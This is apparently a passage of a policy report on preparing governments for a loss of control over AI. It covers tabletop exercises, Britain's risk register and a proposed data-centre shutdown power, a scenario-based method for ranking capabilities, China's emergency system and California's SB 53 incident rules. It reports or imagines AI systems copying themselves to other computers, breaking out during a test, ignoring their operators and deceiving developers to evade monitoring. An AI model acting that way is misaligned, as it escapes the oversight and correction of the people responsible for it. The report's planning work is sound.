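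Participants also tend to ask for whatever would have helped in the crisis they have just rehearsed. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), which shares its name with a report on a different scenario, describes ten exercises with 119 people about a pandemic from an AI-designed virus. The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance, a sensible request that was unlikely to come up in a scenario about robots. RAND plans to look for requests that recur across scenarios, which should help correct for this. The ability to analyse AI systems quickly and independently is a good candidate, because versions of it came up in Robot Insurgency, in the European sessions and in an exercise about a race with China to build AGI.

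Robot Insurgency also spared participants the hardest problem, which was working out who was responsible. They said they needed to know this, and the script gave them the answer in the second turn. They never had to decide whether to trust China when the evidence for a rogue AI was good but incomplete, which is probably what a president would face. RAND had also written the second turn in advance, so the agents spread regardless of what the group had decided in the first, and the exercise couldn't test whether any of the proposed measures would work.

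The economist Thomas Schelling defended crisis games in which at least two teams can't see each other's plans, arguing that they produce misunderstandings, threats and bluffs that no single planner could invent. But a Day After exercise has only one team, and nobody plays China. Planners would learn more about whether cooperation is possible if a second team had to decide whether an American request for help was a trick.

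### Missing comparisons

The four runs used the same scenario with small changes along the way, so nobody can say what difference any one feature made. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) used a more careful design in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China, with 214 participants in 48 teams. The researchers randomly told each team that a new AI weapon was either more or less accurate, and that its crew had either more or less training. They could then compare the teams' decisions to see what difference each feature made.

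RAND could do something similar by giving half its groups reliable information in the first turn about who the attacker was. If those groups did no better than the others, attribution would matter less than participants believe. Smith and colleagues propose future runs with better attribution tools or better-protected infrastructure. This would be a big improvement, particularly if RAND assigned the groups at random.

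*Wargames as Data* (2023) argues that researchers have to trade analytical usefulness against realism and how seriously the players engage. A two-hour exercise that needs no preparation gives up much realism, but it is easy enough to repeat many times and short enough for a deputy secretary to attend.

### Whether exercises improve the response

Some evidence from medicine suggests that exercises help in a real emergency. In March 2017, health services in Manchester held two exercises to test a new plan for distributing casualties among hospitals. One used the scenario of a suicide bombing at the airport. Less than two months later, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 86 health workers, nearly all of whom had responded to that attack. Those who had taken part in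 an exercise felt better prepared and valued having practised the plan recently.

Skryabina and colleagues call this strong objective evidence, which seems too generous for a small voluntary survey about how prepared people felt. Better evidence is scarce. Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues (2026), in *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness*, found 13 studies of table-top exercises for emergencies with many casualties. Only two looked at how people behaved afterwards, and only three looked at the results for patients or the wider system.

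The Manchester exercises also differed from RAND's in that the participants were the people who would respond to a real emergency, and they had a plan to practise. Most participants in Robot Insurgency would have no part in a real response, and the plan they needed didn't exist, so the exercise is better judged as a search for gaps than as training.

### Finding gaps

RAND's best reply to its critics is that an exercise finds gaps and does not estimate probabilities. Sample size matters much less for this purpose, because one group is enough to point out that something is missing. In the second turn of Robot Insurgency, for example, every group proposed measures that required large-scale coordination with companies and foreign governments. Only one group noted that the rogue agents would probably have compromised the telephone and computer networks needed for this coordination.

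Schelling compared this to drawing a face hidden in a picture. The person who drew it can't tell how hard it is to find, and has to show the picture to other people. If each group has a one in four chance of noticing a particular gap, the chance that at least one group notices it is 68% with four groups and 94% with ten. This is a good argument for running many cheap exercises with different kinds of people.

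Exercises don't justify spending money on every gap they reveal, since they give no information about how likely the crisis is. Finding a gap also doesn't mean that anyone will fill it, as Exercise Cygnus showed. Participants in the 1995 exercise complained that the United States might not know who was attacking it, or even that it was under attack, and they wanted one White House office in charge. Thirty years later, participants facing a fictional attack by AI agents were still asking for a way to identify the attacker.

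## Britain's risk register and a method for choosing what to prepare

An exercise can reveal dozens of gaps without showing a government which to fill first. Britain has an official process for choosing which emergencies to prepare for, but it is poorly suited to AI. A group of researchers has proposed another method, which doesn't require anyone to estimate how likely a loss of control is.

### How an emergency gets onto the register

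The British government keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version of it. The latest, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July and contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials describe a reasonable worst case for each risk, then score its likelihood from 1 (below 0.2%) to 5 (above 25%) and its impact from 1 to 5. The impact score reflects the most severe consequences in seven areas, such as human welfare and the economy. A pandemic from an unknown disease now scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact.

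Mengesha and colleagues criticise the assessment for looking only two years ahead and for leaving out anything with less than a one in 100,000 chance of happening in a year. Both limits appear in an older guide to the method, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). (The guide gives one in 100,000 as 0.00001%, which is one in ten million.) The first criticism is partly out of date, because officials now look two years ahead for malicious acts, such as cyberattacks, and five years ahead for everything else. The 2026 guide mentions no minimum likelihood.

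The old minimum probability would not necessarily have excluded loss of control from the register. Some forecasts put the probability far above one in 100,000, and the rule had an exception for cases where "potential perpetrators have both the intent and capability" to attack and Britain is vulnerable. Officials presumably had terrorists and hostile states in mind, but an AI agent that had already broken into a company's computers might come close to qualifying for the exception.

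Another rule in the older guide looks like a bigger obstacle because it let officials leave out a risk, and mark it for later review, if there was not enough evidence to assess it. This makes sense for a list that ranks risks against one another, but it also makes a danger nobody understands less likely to get a plan.

### Why AI counts as a chronic risk

The government divides risks into acute and chronic. An acute risk is a distinct event that needs an emergency response, such as a fire or a terrorist attack. A chronic risk is a long-term challenge that wears down the economy, security or way of life. Climate change and AI are examples in the 2026 guide. Chronic risks have their own publication, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, first issued in 2025. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates emergency planning, said in the 2023 register that it had left chronic risks out to keep the document usable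 for people who respond to emergencies.

The 2023 register was less definite about AI, describing its implications as "spanning chronic and acute", according to Tech Monitor. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next edition would include loss-of-control scenarios. Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied in a written parliamentary answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the register referred to AI as a chronic risk. He added that the science department keeps a separate AI risk register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios. The new national register appeared five months later. Its guide still called AI a chronic risk, and the additions it described did not include loss of control.

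AI as a whole is probably a chronic risk, since it will change the economy for decades. Climate change will too, but the register still lists floods and heatwaves as acute risks. Officials could treat AI the same way, covering the general trend in a separate document and a sudden loss of control in the register. At present, AI appears in the register mainly as something that makes other emergencies worse. Departments must explain, for example, how it affects the risk of a cyberattack.

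The government's best defence is all-hazards planning, since a hospital without electricity needs generators whether a storm or an AI system caused the blackout. The older guide tells officials to avoid listing several risks with similar effects. All-hazards planning works well for looking after victims but less well for stopping the cause. A storm ends on its own, but responders to an AI incident may have to identify the model, contact its developer and cut off the computers it is running on, none of which a plan for storms covers.

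### Assessing what the government can do

The 2026 National Capabilities Assessment examined how well the government could respond to the emergencies on its list. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), the Cabinet Office's report on the first year of its resilience programme, describes the assessment as internal and says that the government is addressing the "systemic findings". It doesn't say what those findings are, so outsiders don't know how many of the capabilities passed.

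The assessment improves on ranking risks, because a high score for a pandemic doesn't show whether anyone can handle one. But it measures the government against planning assumptions based on reasonable worst cases, so it can easily have the same gaps as the list of risks. Mengesha and colleagues call it the only current way Britain could prepare for a sudden AI emergency, but it won't help with that until somebody adds one to the scenarios. There may soon be an opportunity to do so, since the Cabinet Office is reviewing how the risk assessment works, partly to consider several scenarios, and plans to make changes from 2027.

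### Choosing without a forecast

Experts disagree widely about the probability of losing control of AI, which makes it a good example of deep uncertainty. Planners in other fields have faced the same problem. A family preparing for winter can store a torch and a week's food, which would help in both a flood and a power cut, without settling which is more likely. It might also buy sandbags if they were cheap and a flood would ruin the family.

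RAND researchers developed a formal version of this approach, called Robust Decision Making, in the early 2000s, and related methods have shaped Dutch flood defences and American military planning. Mengesha and colleagues apply it to AI. They imagine an unreleased model that copies itself to rented cloud computers, and ask who would notice if this happened today, which agency would be responsible, and what legal powers that agency would need to stop the model. A civil servant can answer these questions this week without taking a view on whether the event will happen.

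The researchers begin with four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each class they choose three yes-or-no questions. For loss of control, the questions are whether access to the AI is concentrated in a few places, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI systems have already begun to improve themselves. The answers can combine in eight ways, and the researchers aim to find a scenario for each. If several fit, they choose a more severe one.

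They do this to avoid a list that reflects whatever its compilers were worried about at the time. In the mid-2000s the US government used 15 planning scenarios to work out which capabilities the country needed. Twelve of them involved terrorism, so the list of capabilities was much better suited to terrorism than to anything else.

A capability, in this method, is something a government can do to a particular target, such as cutting off a model that is already in use. For every scenario, the raters answer three yes-or-no questions about each capability:

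- **Applicable:** does the scenario create a need for it?
- **Deployable:** could a competent government improvise it in time?
- **Necessary:** would the response fail without it?

They also score its effectiveness and side effects from 1 (low) to 3 (high). Each scenario has a severity of 1 (national), 2 (a global catastrophe) or 3 (a threat to humanity's existence).

A government can then apply whichever decision rule it likes. Under the *no-regret rule*, a capability passes in a scenario if it is applicable, its effectiveness is at least 2 and its side effects are at most 2. Under the *worst-case rule*, it passes if it is necessary, its effectiveness is at least 2 and the severity is 3. A capability's overall score is the share of all scenarios in which it passes.

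### Scoring one capability by hand

Suppose the capability is ordering a company to suspend an AI model that people are already using. These four scenarios and their ratings are invented:

| Scenario | Severity | Applicable | Deployable | Necessary | Effectiveness | Side effects | No-regret rule | Worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals' purchasing agents empty the medicine stocks | 1 | Yes | Yes | No | 3 | 1 | Pass | Fail |
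| A coding assistant puts hidden flaws in software worldwide | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 | 2 | Pass | Fail |
| A model running many countries' power grids ignores its operators | 3 | Yes | No | Yes | 3 | 3 | Fail | Pass |
| A model has copied itself to thousands of computers abroad | 3 | Yes | No | No | 1 | 2 | Fail | Fail |

In the hospital scenario, suspension works well but isn't necessary, because staff could order medicines themselves. It only partly works against the coding assistant, because the flaws already in the software would remain. In the power grid scenario, it would stop the model but also cause blackouts, so it passes the worst-case rule but fails the no-regret rule. In the last scenario, suspending the official service would not affect the copies.

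The capability therefore scores 50% under the no-regret rule and 25% under the worst-case rule. Deployability shows which scenarios a government would have to prepare for in advance, here the two most severe, but doesn't affect either score.

As in RAND's exercises, "no-regret" has a narrower meaning here than usual. If no AI crisis ever happens, the money could still be wasted.

### What the pilot found

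The researchers piloted the method in the summer of 2026. They listed 65 capabilities but had time to rate only 13, each at most twice, and they did the rating themselves instead of recruiting a panel of experts. They say they hold the specific ranking "lightly" and describe the pilot as a demonstration of what the method could show.

Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries, both forms of coordination, ranked highest under most of the rules. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that a government could therefore start work before agreeing on how much risk to accept. But the rules agree partly because they overlap. Four of the five require an effectiveness of at least 2, and two of those are stricter versions of two others. The fifth counts only capabilities that can stop the crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions passed in only 4% of scenarios, and cutting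 off a model in use came first with 32%. A government's first choice would therefore still depend on whether it wanted to organise its response or stop the AI.

Loss of control and concentration of power were the most demanding classes of scenario. Some loss-of-control scenarios required up to 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control, against 36% for cyberattacks, where existing institutions could provide more of what was needed.

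If all 12 capabilities are indispensable, a government with 11 of them is no better prepared than one with none, at least in that scenario. This makes the ranking harder to use, because buying capabilities in order until the money runs out works only if each one is useful without the rest. The raters also judged each capability as if the ones needed after it were already in place, so an early-warning system gets credit for a response that might not exist. This is a reasonable way to keep the ratings consistent, but it probably makes the first few purchases look more valuable than they would be.

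### The weights nobody chose

A method that leaves out probabilities still has to weigh scenarios against one another. In the invented example, each scenario counts for a quarter of the score. Adding three more versions of the hospital scenario, with purchasing agents at supermarkets, airlines and pharmacies and the same ratings, would raise the no-regret score for ordering a suspension from 50% to 71% (five out of seven) and lower its worst-case score from 25% to 14% (one out of seven). Ordering a suspension would then look more useful in general and less important as insurance, even though nobody had learned anything new about AI.

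Mengesha and colleagues accept that without weights, "library composition becomes the implicit weighting", and that a different team would have drawn up different scenarios. They reply that anyone can at least see which questions they used to generate the scenarios. A government could easily add probabilities, but it would then be relying on forecasts again.

This is a fair reply to the problem of near-duplicates, because the yes-or-no questions limit how many similar scenarios can get in. It doesn't justify the choice of the four classes, which came from dangers that the existing literature treats as most worrying. The scenarios may also contain a hidden forecast of how fast AI will progress. The researchers compared them with five possible worlds that the Government Office for Science had described for 2030. Every scenario could happen in at least two of those worlds, but only 14% fitted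 the one called Slow Burn, and the library as a whole was closer to Take-off. A minister who expects slow progress has some reason to think that the list better suits people who expect fast progress.

### More capabilities than money

Another criticism is that the method neglects opportunity cost. Mengesha and colleagues admit that a broad set of scenarios will produce a list of capabilities "well beyond realistic resource constraints", but their ratings don't include price. A capability that requires only money and staff time gets the lowest score for side effects, whether it costs £1 million or £1 billion.

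Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a department has £90 million. One capability costs all of it and passes in 80% of the scenarios. Two others cost £40 million and £50 million, and pass in 60% and 50%. The ranking puts the most expensive one first. But if the two cheaper ones help in mostly different scenarios, they could cover 90% between them for the same money. Readers could work out how much the two overlap from the table of ratings, but they would have to find the prices elsewhere.

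It is harder to compare spending on AI with spending that has nothing to do with it. About 6.3 million properties in England are in areas at risk of flooding, and the UK government puts the chance of a pandemic at between 5% and 25% over five years. A method that compares AI capabilities with one another can't show whether any of them is a better use of money than a flood barrier. To decide that, a minister would still have to compare the odds with a break-even point.

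The researchers reply that their method is meant to rank priorities, not divide up a budget. They also recommend starting with measures that cost very little. A government could name a lead institution for each kind of AI crisis, and check whether it has working contacts with AI companies, their suppliers and foreign regulators. They cite research by Chatham House, a London think tank, which found that governments built such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis and Covid-19, when it would have been more useful to have them beforehand. This answers the budget objection for the first few items on the list, but not for expensive ones such as equipment for shutting down data centres.

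Australia also needs to decide who would lead the response to an AI emergency, and doing so in advance would cost almost nothing. Its national crisis framework assigns a lead minister to each of several kinds of emergency, including cyber incidents, but the 2024 edition had no separate entry for AI. If an AI system attacked the power grid, the ministers for energy and cyber security could each reasonably expect to lead, or expect the other to.

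### A switch for British data centres

In the pilot, four capabilities were needed only in the scenarios that threatened humanity's existence. All four were forms of containment, aimed at computing power, models, services in use and infrastructure. Preparing for the worst cases would therefore largely mean being able to shut these down.

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 already lets British ministers make temporary emergency regulations when an emergency threatens serious damage, for example by cutting off electricity or communications, and existing law may not be enough. No government has used that part of the Act, even during Covid-19. Regulations under it could probably authorise the closure of a data centre, but they wouldn't ensure that anyone there had practised closing it. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, discussed powers for AI emergencies in a 2025 report,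 *Preparing for AI Security Incidents*.

In 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a more specific power in *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The campaign group Control AI supported it, as did 11 other MPs from several parties, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*. The amendment would have allowed regulations giving a minister the power to shut down a data centre or an AI system running in one. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

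- Somebody or something had compromised an important computer network.
- An AI system had caused or contributed to the problem.
- The result could be catastrophic, such as large-scale disruption to essential services.

Much of the amendment dealt with preparation. Data centres would have to install the equipment needed to obey an order, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular drills. After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening. The minister would have to explain the order to Parliament within seven days. If officials themselves went in and turned off the machines, the company could ask the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation. The drills are probably the most valuable part, but they would cost data centres money even if no minister ever gave an order.

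The amendment's supporters seem to have missed a gap in its definition of an emergency, which covers only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain, or to essential services. A model that escaped while its developer was still testing it might not count, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 got out during a test. Yet Andrea Miotti, the head of Control AI, said the amendment would help if somebody was developing a superintelligent AI in Britain.

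The House of Commons debated the bill on 16 June 2026. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) shows that MPs voted on three other amendments but not on Sobel's, and then passed the bill without it. In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers and called them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*.

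The government rejected the idea in September because, according to a BBC report repeated in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model was still available elsewhere. The argument works for a model that has copied itself to computers abroad, but it is weak for one that runs in a London data centre and is disrupting British hospitals, because a shutdown in London might be enough to stop it. The switch could therefore be worth having even though it would often be useless. A stronger objection would be that ministers might misuse the power, a danger better documented in the American debate.

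On 19 October the government proposed its own amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it is meant to help officials understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with details to follow in later regulations. In the opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Elle Smith (2026) reads it as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. If that reading is right, the government turned down an emergency power and asked instead for a power to investigate at any time. Inspection could well do more to prevent an incident, but it would not let the government shut anything down.

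## China's emergency-response system and AI

China's general emergency system already lets officials close off areas and stop factories at short notice. They may therefore not need a specific power to shut down data centres in an AI emergency, like the one the British government turned down. Outsiders know much less about whether Chinese officials could recognise a loss of control in time, or have ever practised for one.

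### One plan and three systems

China's emergency-response system is known as "One Plan, Three Systems". The "plan" is a set of written emergency plans, from a national one down to those of counties and companies. The three systems are the institutions that respond to emergencies, the procedures they follow, and the laws that authorise them. China has used this framework since the early 2000s, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in November 2025).

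The Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases. In the *prevention and preparedness* phase for a flood, engineers strengthen the embankments and the county stores boats. In *monitoring and early warning*, forecasters watch the river and officials issue an alert. *Response and rescue* covers the evacuation, and *recovery and reconstruction* covers the repairs and the inquiry into what went wrong.

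The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council (China's cabinet) issued the current *National Emergency Response Plan* in February 2025, replacing a version from 2005. Warnings have four levels, from blue (lowest) to red (highest). After issuing a warning, officials can suspend work, production and transport, and in an emergency they can requisition property. Provincial leaders normally command the response to a major emergency, but the central leadership can set up a national headquarters.

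Two of the plan's rules would suit a loss of control over AI well. Officials must "decisively" raise the level of response to extreme events that are low-probability but high-risk. They must also immediately report anything that could grow into a major emergency, even if it is still small. Officials would often wait longer under Gruetzemacher's rule of thumb.

The system gives most responsibility to the place where an emergency happens. This suits AI less well, because an AI agent could be running on rented computers in ten provinces at once. Provinces can handle a shared emergency jointly or pass it up to Beijing, but someone would first have to notice that unusual incidents in different provinces were connected.

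### What the documents provide for AI

"AI security" appears once in the national plan, in a list of things for officials to monitor. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks from AI, because the list also includes earthquakes and infectious diseases. That seems like weak evidence, since the list also includes plant pests and food safety. AI is missing from the plan's list of emergency types, and no agency is assigned to lead the response to an AI emergency. The Cyberspace Administration of China leads on cyber and data security, so it would probably deal with an escaped model. If AI purchasing agents had emptied hospitals of antibiotics, the National Health Commission would also have a good claim to lead.

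TC260, a national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, has produced more specific material. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework* of September 2024 said only that nobody could rule out a future AI obtaining resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with people for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The September 2025 update added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance.

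That scenario is narrower than the Safety Report's definition because it requires an AI system to seek power. Official guidelines on AI agents, issued in May 2026, use the term more loosely and list "operational loss of control" alongside ordinary software weaknesses. Under these guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents.

In September 2025 TC260 also issued an emergency guide for companies that offer generative AI, such as chatbots. It covers ten types of security incident, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, and sorts them into four levels of severity. It sets out what to do in each of the four phases. The guide is probably the closest thing to an AI emergency plan that China has published, but companies don't have to follow it.

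| Document | Status | What it provides for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency Response Law | Law | The four phases, for emergencies in general |
| Cybersecurity Law, updated October 2025 | Law | General language on monitoring and assessing AI risks |
| Interim Measures on generative AI, 2023 | Binding regulation | Registration and a security assessment for many public services |
| National Emergency Response Plan, 2025 | Binding on officials | Monitoring of "AI security" |
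| Basic Security Requirements, April 2025 | Recommended standard | Tests for 31 risks before release |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, updated September 2025 | Guidance | The principle of preventing loss of control |
| Emergency guide for generative AI, September 2025 | Guidance | Incident types, severity levels and steps for each phase |

As Zhang and colleagues point out, catastrophic risk has therefore entered Chinese policy through guidance rather than binding rules. They add that such guidance may eventually become mandatory.

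### Deciding in advance what a test result means

Zhang and colleagues propose to fill part of this gap with *frontier safety policies*, which twelve companies worldwide had published by December 2025. In such a policy, a developer states which dangerous abilities it will test for, which results would be worrying, and how it will respond to them. Zhang and colleagues credit Holden Karnofsky, who writes on AI risk, with the general form of these promises: if a model can do X, the company must have safeguard Y in place. Such a promise, like the town's rule for closing its bridge, doesn't depend on a forecast.

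Developers would have to assess whether a model could escape control and copy itself, or help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out serious cyberattacks. They could ask the model questions, give it long practical tasks, or measure how much better people perform a dangerous task with the model than with other tools. The paper covers catastrophes that cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage.

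Suppose a developer tests whether a model can copy itself to another computer and keep running there. It sets a "yellow line" at success in 5% of attempts and a "red line" at 50%. At 2%, work continues as normal. At 8%, the developer has to apply the extra protections it named beforehand, such as stricter isolation during tests. At 60%, it can't release the model, and may have to stop developing it. (The percentages are invented. The coloured lines come from a voluntary framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published in July 2025.)

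Zhang and colleagues' proposal would fit fairly easily into what Chinese companies already do. Before offering a model to the public, companies document its training data and their plans for monitoring it. They also test it for the 31 risks in the recommended standard, which cover areas such as content, discrimination and reliability. The proposal would add a safety policy to the documents and catastrophic risks to the tests. Regulators could refuse to register a model unless the company had done both.

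The first phase of the emergency system includes writing the thresholds, and the second includes repeated testing. The paper compares such tests to earthquake monitoring. The comparison is a little too comforting, because a model, unlike an earthquake, might change when somebody measures it.

For the third phase, the paper suggests that developers suspend access to a dangerous model, including for their own staff, and that cloud companies cut off the computers it needs. For the fourth, it suggests regular table-top exercises and reviews that look for mistakes without punishing anyone. But the paper gives these phases much less attention. Zhang and colleagues write that they are more interested in fire-resistant building codes than in fire escapes. Most of what they call emergency preparedness is therefore prevention, and the paper offers only a few suggestions for a provincial official dealing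 with an escaped model.

The proposal also depends on a register of services offered to the public. Companies don't need to register models they are still testing, and one of the OpenAI models involved in the July 2026 break-in had not been released. Zhang and colleagues want testing throughout development, but a regulator whose main threat is to refuse registration has little leverage over a company until that company wants to launch a service.

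The paper also leaves open whether companies or the state would set the thresholds. A company that chose its own could set them so high that it never had to act. Voluntary promises have a poor record. Three Chinese companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and none did. Western companies haven't always kept their promises either. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development. Zhang and colleagues reasonably treat this record as an argument for putting the requirements into law.

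### The promised law

China's State Council included an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024. On 31 July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said it would speed up the law, as reported in TMTPost's *NDRC to Speed Up the AI Law*. The agency made much the same promise on 3 November. As of 4 November, China still had no dedicated national AI law, according to Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026).

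Zhou (2026), in *How to Deal with the Risk of AI Replacing Jobs*, reports that in the November statement Wang Ruomeng, an official at the agency, promised safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system and regular reviews of whether the rules still work. The government would encourage companies to disclose risks promptly and report incidents. It would also give them time to adapt and set up "sandboxes" where they could experiment under supervision, with plans prepared in advance to limit any harm. Wang didn't say whether reporting would be compulsory, which would greatly affect whether officials heard about a loss of control early.

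### A warning in an official journal

Two weeks later *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, printed a much more alarming statement. In *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. During an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that conflict with what people expect, and could even threaten human survival. The essay adds that no country could manage such risks alone. (In September China and the United States had agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as participants in RAND's exercises had wanted.)

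According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The post warns that some may read it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and that it doesn't call for slowing down. Qing Yuan also wants industry to have room to experiment, and gives no example of the "signs". *Who Should Take the Blame If AI Gets Out of Control?* (Zhong, 2026), a commentary on the journal's website after the July break-in, similarly described loss of control as a real risk but insisted that refusing to develop or use AI was never the answer.

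Chinese policy follows the second half of that sentence at least as much as the first. The State Council (2025) set targets for AI agents and other new AI products to reach over 70% adoption by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. A government would be unlikely to set these targets if it assumed AI agents would escape control, but it might if it saw that as a serious but uncertain possibility, thought the benefits were large, and expected safeguards to keep up. China's position is therefore a fairly clear case of planning for an event without predicting it, though the targets leave very little time for safeguards to catch up.

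The push to adopt AI extends to the emergency services. In *China's emergency management authorities step up use of AI model* (Jiang, 2025), an official says that an AI model called Jiu'an serves as the "intelligent brain" of the national emergency command headquarters. Jiu'an may well help in a flood, but in an AI emergency, responders would have to decide whether they could still trust it and would need to know how to work without it.

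### How the system has performed

The best public evidence concerns OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026. According to Zhang and colleagues, a government vulnerability database carried a warning in February that someone could take over or mislead the agent. In March, the national computer emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand its users and delete emails or important company data. Central regulators restricted OpenClaw's use in state-owned companies and government agencies.

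This shows that the authorities can act quickly on a warning, before a disaster. But it was an easy test, because everybody knew what the software was and the restrictions applied to organisations the state already controlled. A model that hid copies of itself on private computers would be much harder to deal with, however much authority officials had.

The main criticism of relying on a general emergency system is that it provides authority and speed, but officials still need to know what to use them on. In January 2026, *Research Report on AI Safety Governance*, from the government-affiliated China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, described AI safety defences as still exploratory and traditional management as hard to adapt. A defender of the system could reply that no country has solved detection, and that authority takes longer to create than a detection test. Britain's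 argument over data centres gives the second point some support.

Rehearsal should be easier to arrange. Under the national plan, whichever department leads on a type of emergency must hold regular drills, and officials can be punished for not holding them. No department leads on AI, so it isn't clear who would be punished for failing to hold AI drills. Planners can use a recommended national standard, *Approaches to Scenario Construction for Emergency Plans*, in force since July 2026, which covers choosing scenarios, listing the tasks they create and checking whether responders could carry them out.

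The way the system assigns blame may discourage disclosure. The plan forbids officials to delay or conceal reports, and normally requires a press conference within 24 hours of the most serious emergencies. But investigators' findings are also used to hold people responsible. A company that lost control of a model for an hour and regained it would have a strong reason to keep quiet, even though other developers would need to know about the near miss.

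Outsiders can't tell how much of this happens in private. Chinese agencies may have classified plans for an escaped model and may have rehearsed them. Some companies probably know more than they publish. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication without releasing the results, and only three of 13 Chinese developers in a Concordia AI survey had published any risk evaluations. Secrecy is weak evidence either way about preparedness, since Britain also kept Exercise Cygnus secret, and that exercise had found a list of failures. The government could at least announce which agency would take charge, so that a worried engineer would know whom to call. This would give an attacker no useful information.

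## Rules for reporting an incident and declaring an emergency

A response plan for AI needs an agreed signal for when to act. Without one, officials might still be debating whether an incident is serious after the chance to contain it has passed. A town can close its bridge when the river reaches a set level, but AI planners have no measurement that simple.

Companies and governments also need signals for three decisions: whether a company should report an incident, whether a government should declare an emergency, and whether several governments should act together. An unnecessary report wastes a few hours of an official's time, while an unnecessary emergency declaration could cut hospitals off from software they depend on. It therefore makes sense to require reports on weak evidence and to require much stronger evidence for declaring an emergency. California and the European Union have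 written detailed rules for company reports, but those rules don't cover when a government should declare an emergency.

### California's four kinds of incident

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the governor had vetoed an earlier bill on the most powerful AI models and then asked a group of experts to help design a new policy.

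The text of the law, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a collection of AI laws, covers anyone who has trained or started to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations (100 million billion billion). These developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
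- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- People lose control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The law defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The causes it lists include a model evading the control of its developer or user.

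The law doesn't define loss of control. It presumably covers cases in which people easily regain control, which the Safety Report's definition leaves out, but it counts them only if somebody is hurt. Deception is the only kind of incident that a developer must report before any harm has occurred. The law sensibly excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it, so companies needn't file a report every time researchers get a model to lie. But people could dispute whether this exclusion applies to the July 2026 break-in, which began during a test of hacking, not deception.

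A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another appropriate authority within 24 hours. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined for failing to report. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of their annual revenue.

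Developers and the public send the ordinary reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services through a confidential portal, described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The office must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. It can pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From January 2027 it must publish a yearly summary that doesn't identify the companies.

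Large developers must also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI, normally every three months. This could be one of the law's most useful provisions, because outsiders know least about models that companies haven't released. But the law doesn't let the office suspend a model, and it doesn't specify what the governor should do with a report. Federal rules may eventually replace California's. The office can accept compliance with an equally strict federal rule, and the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require reporting.

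### Europe's deadlines

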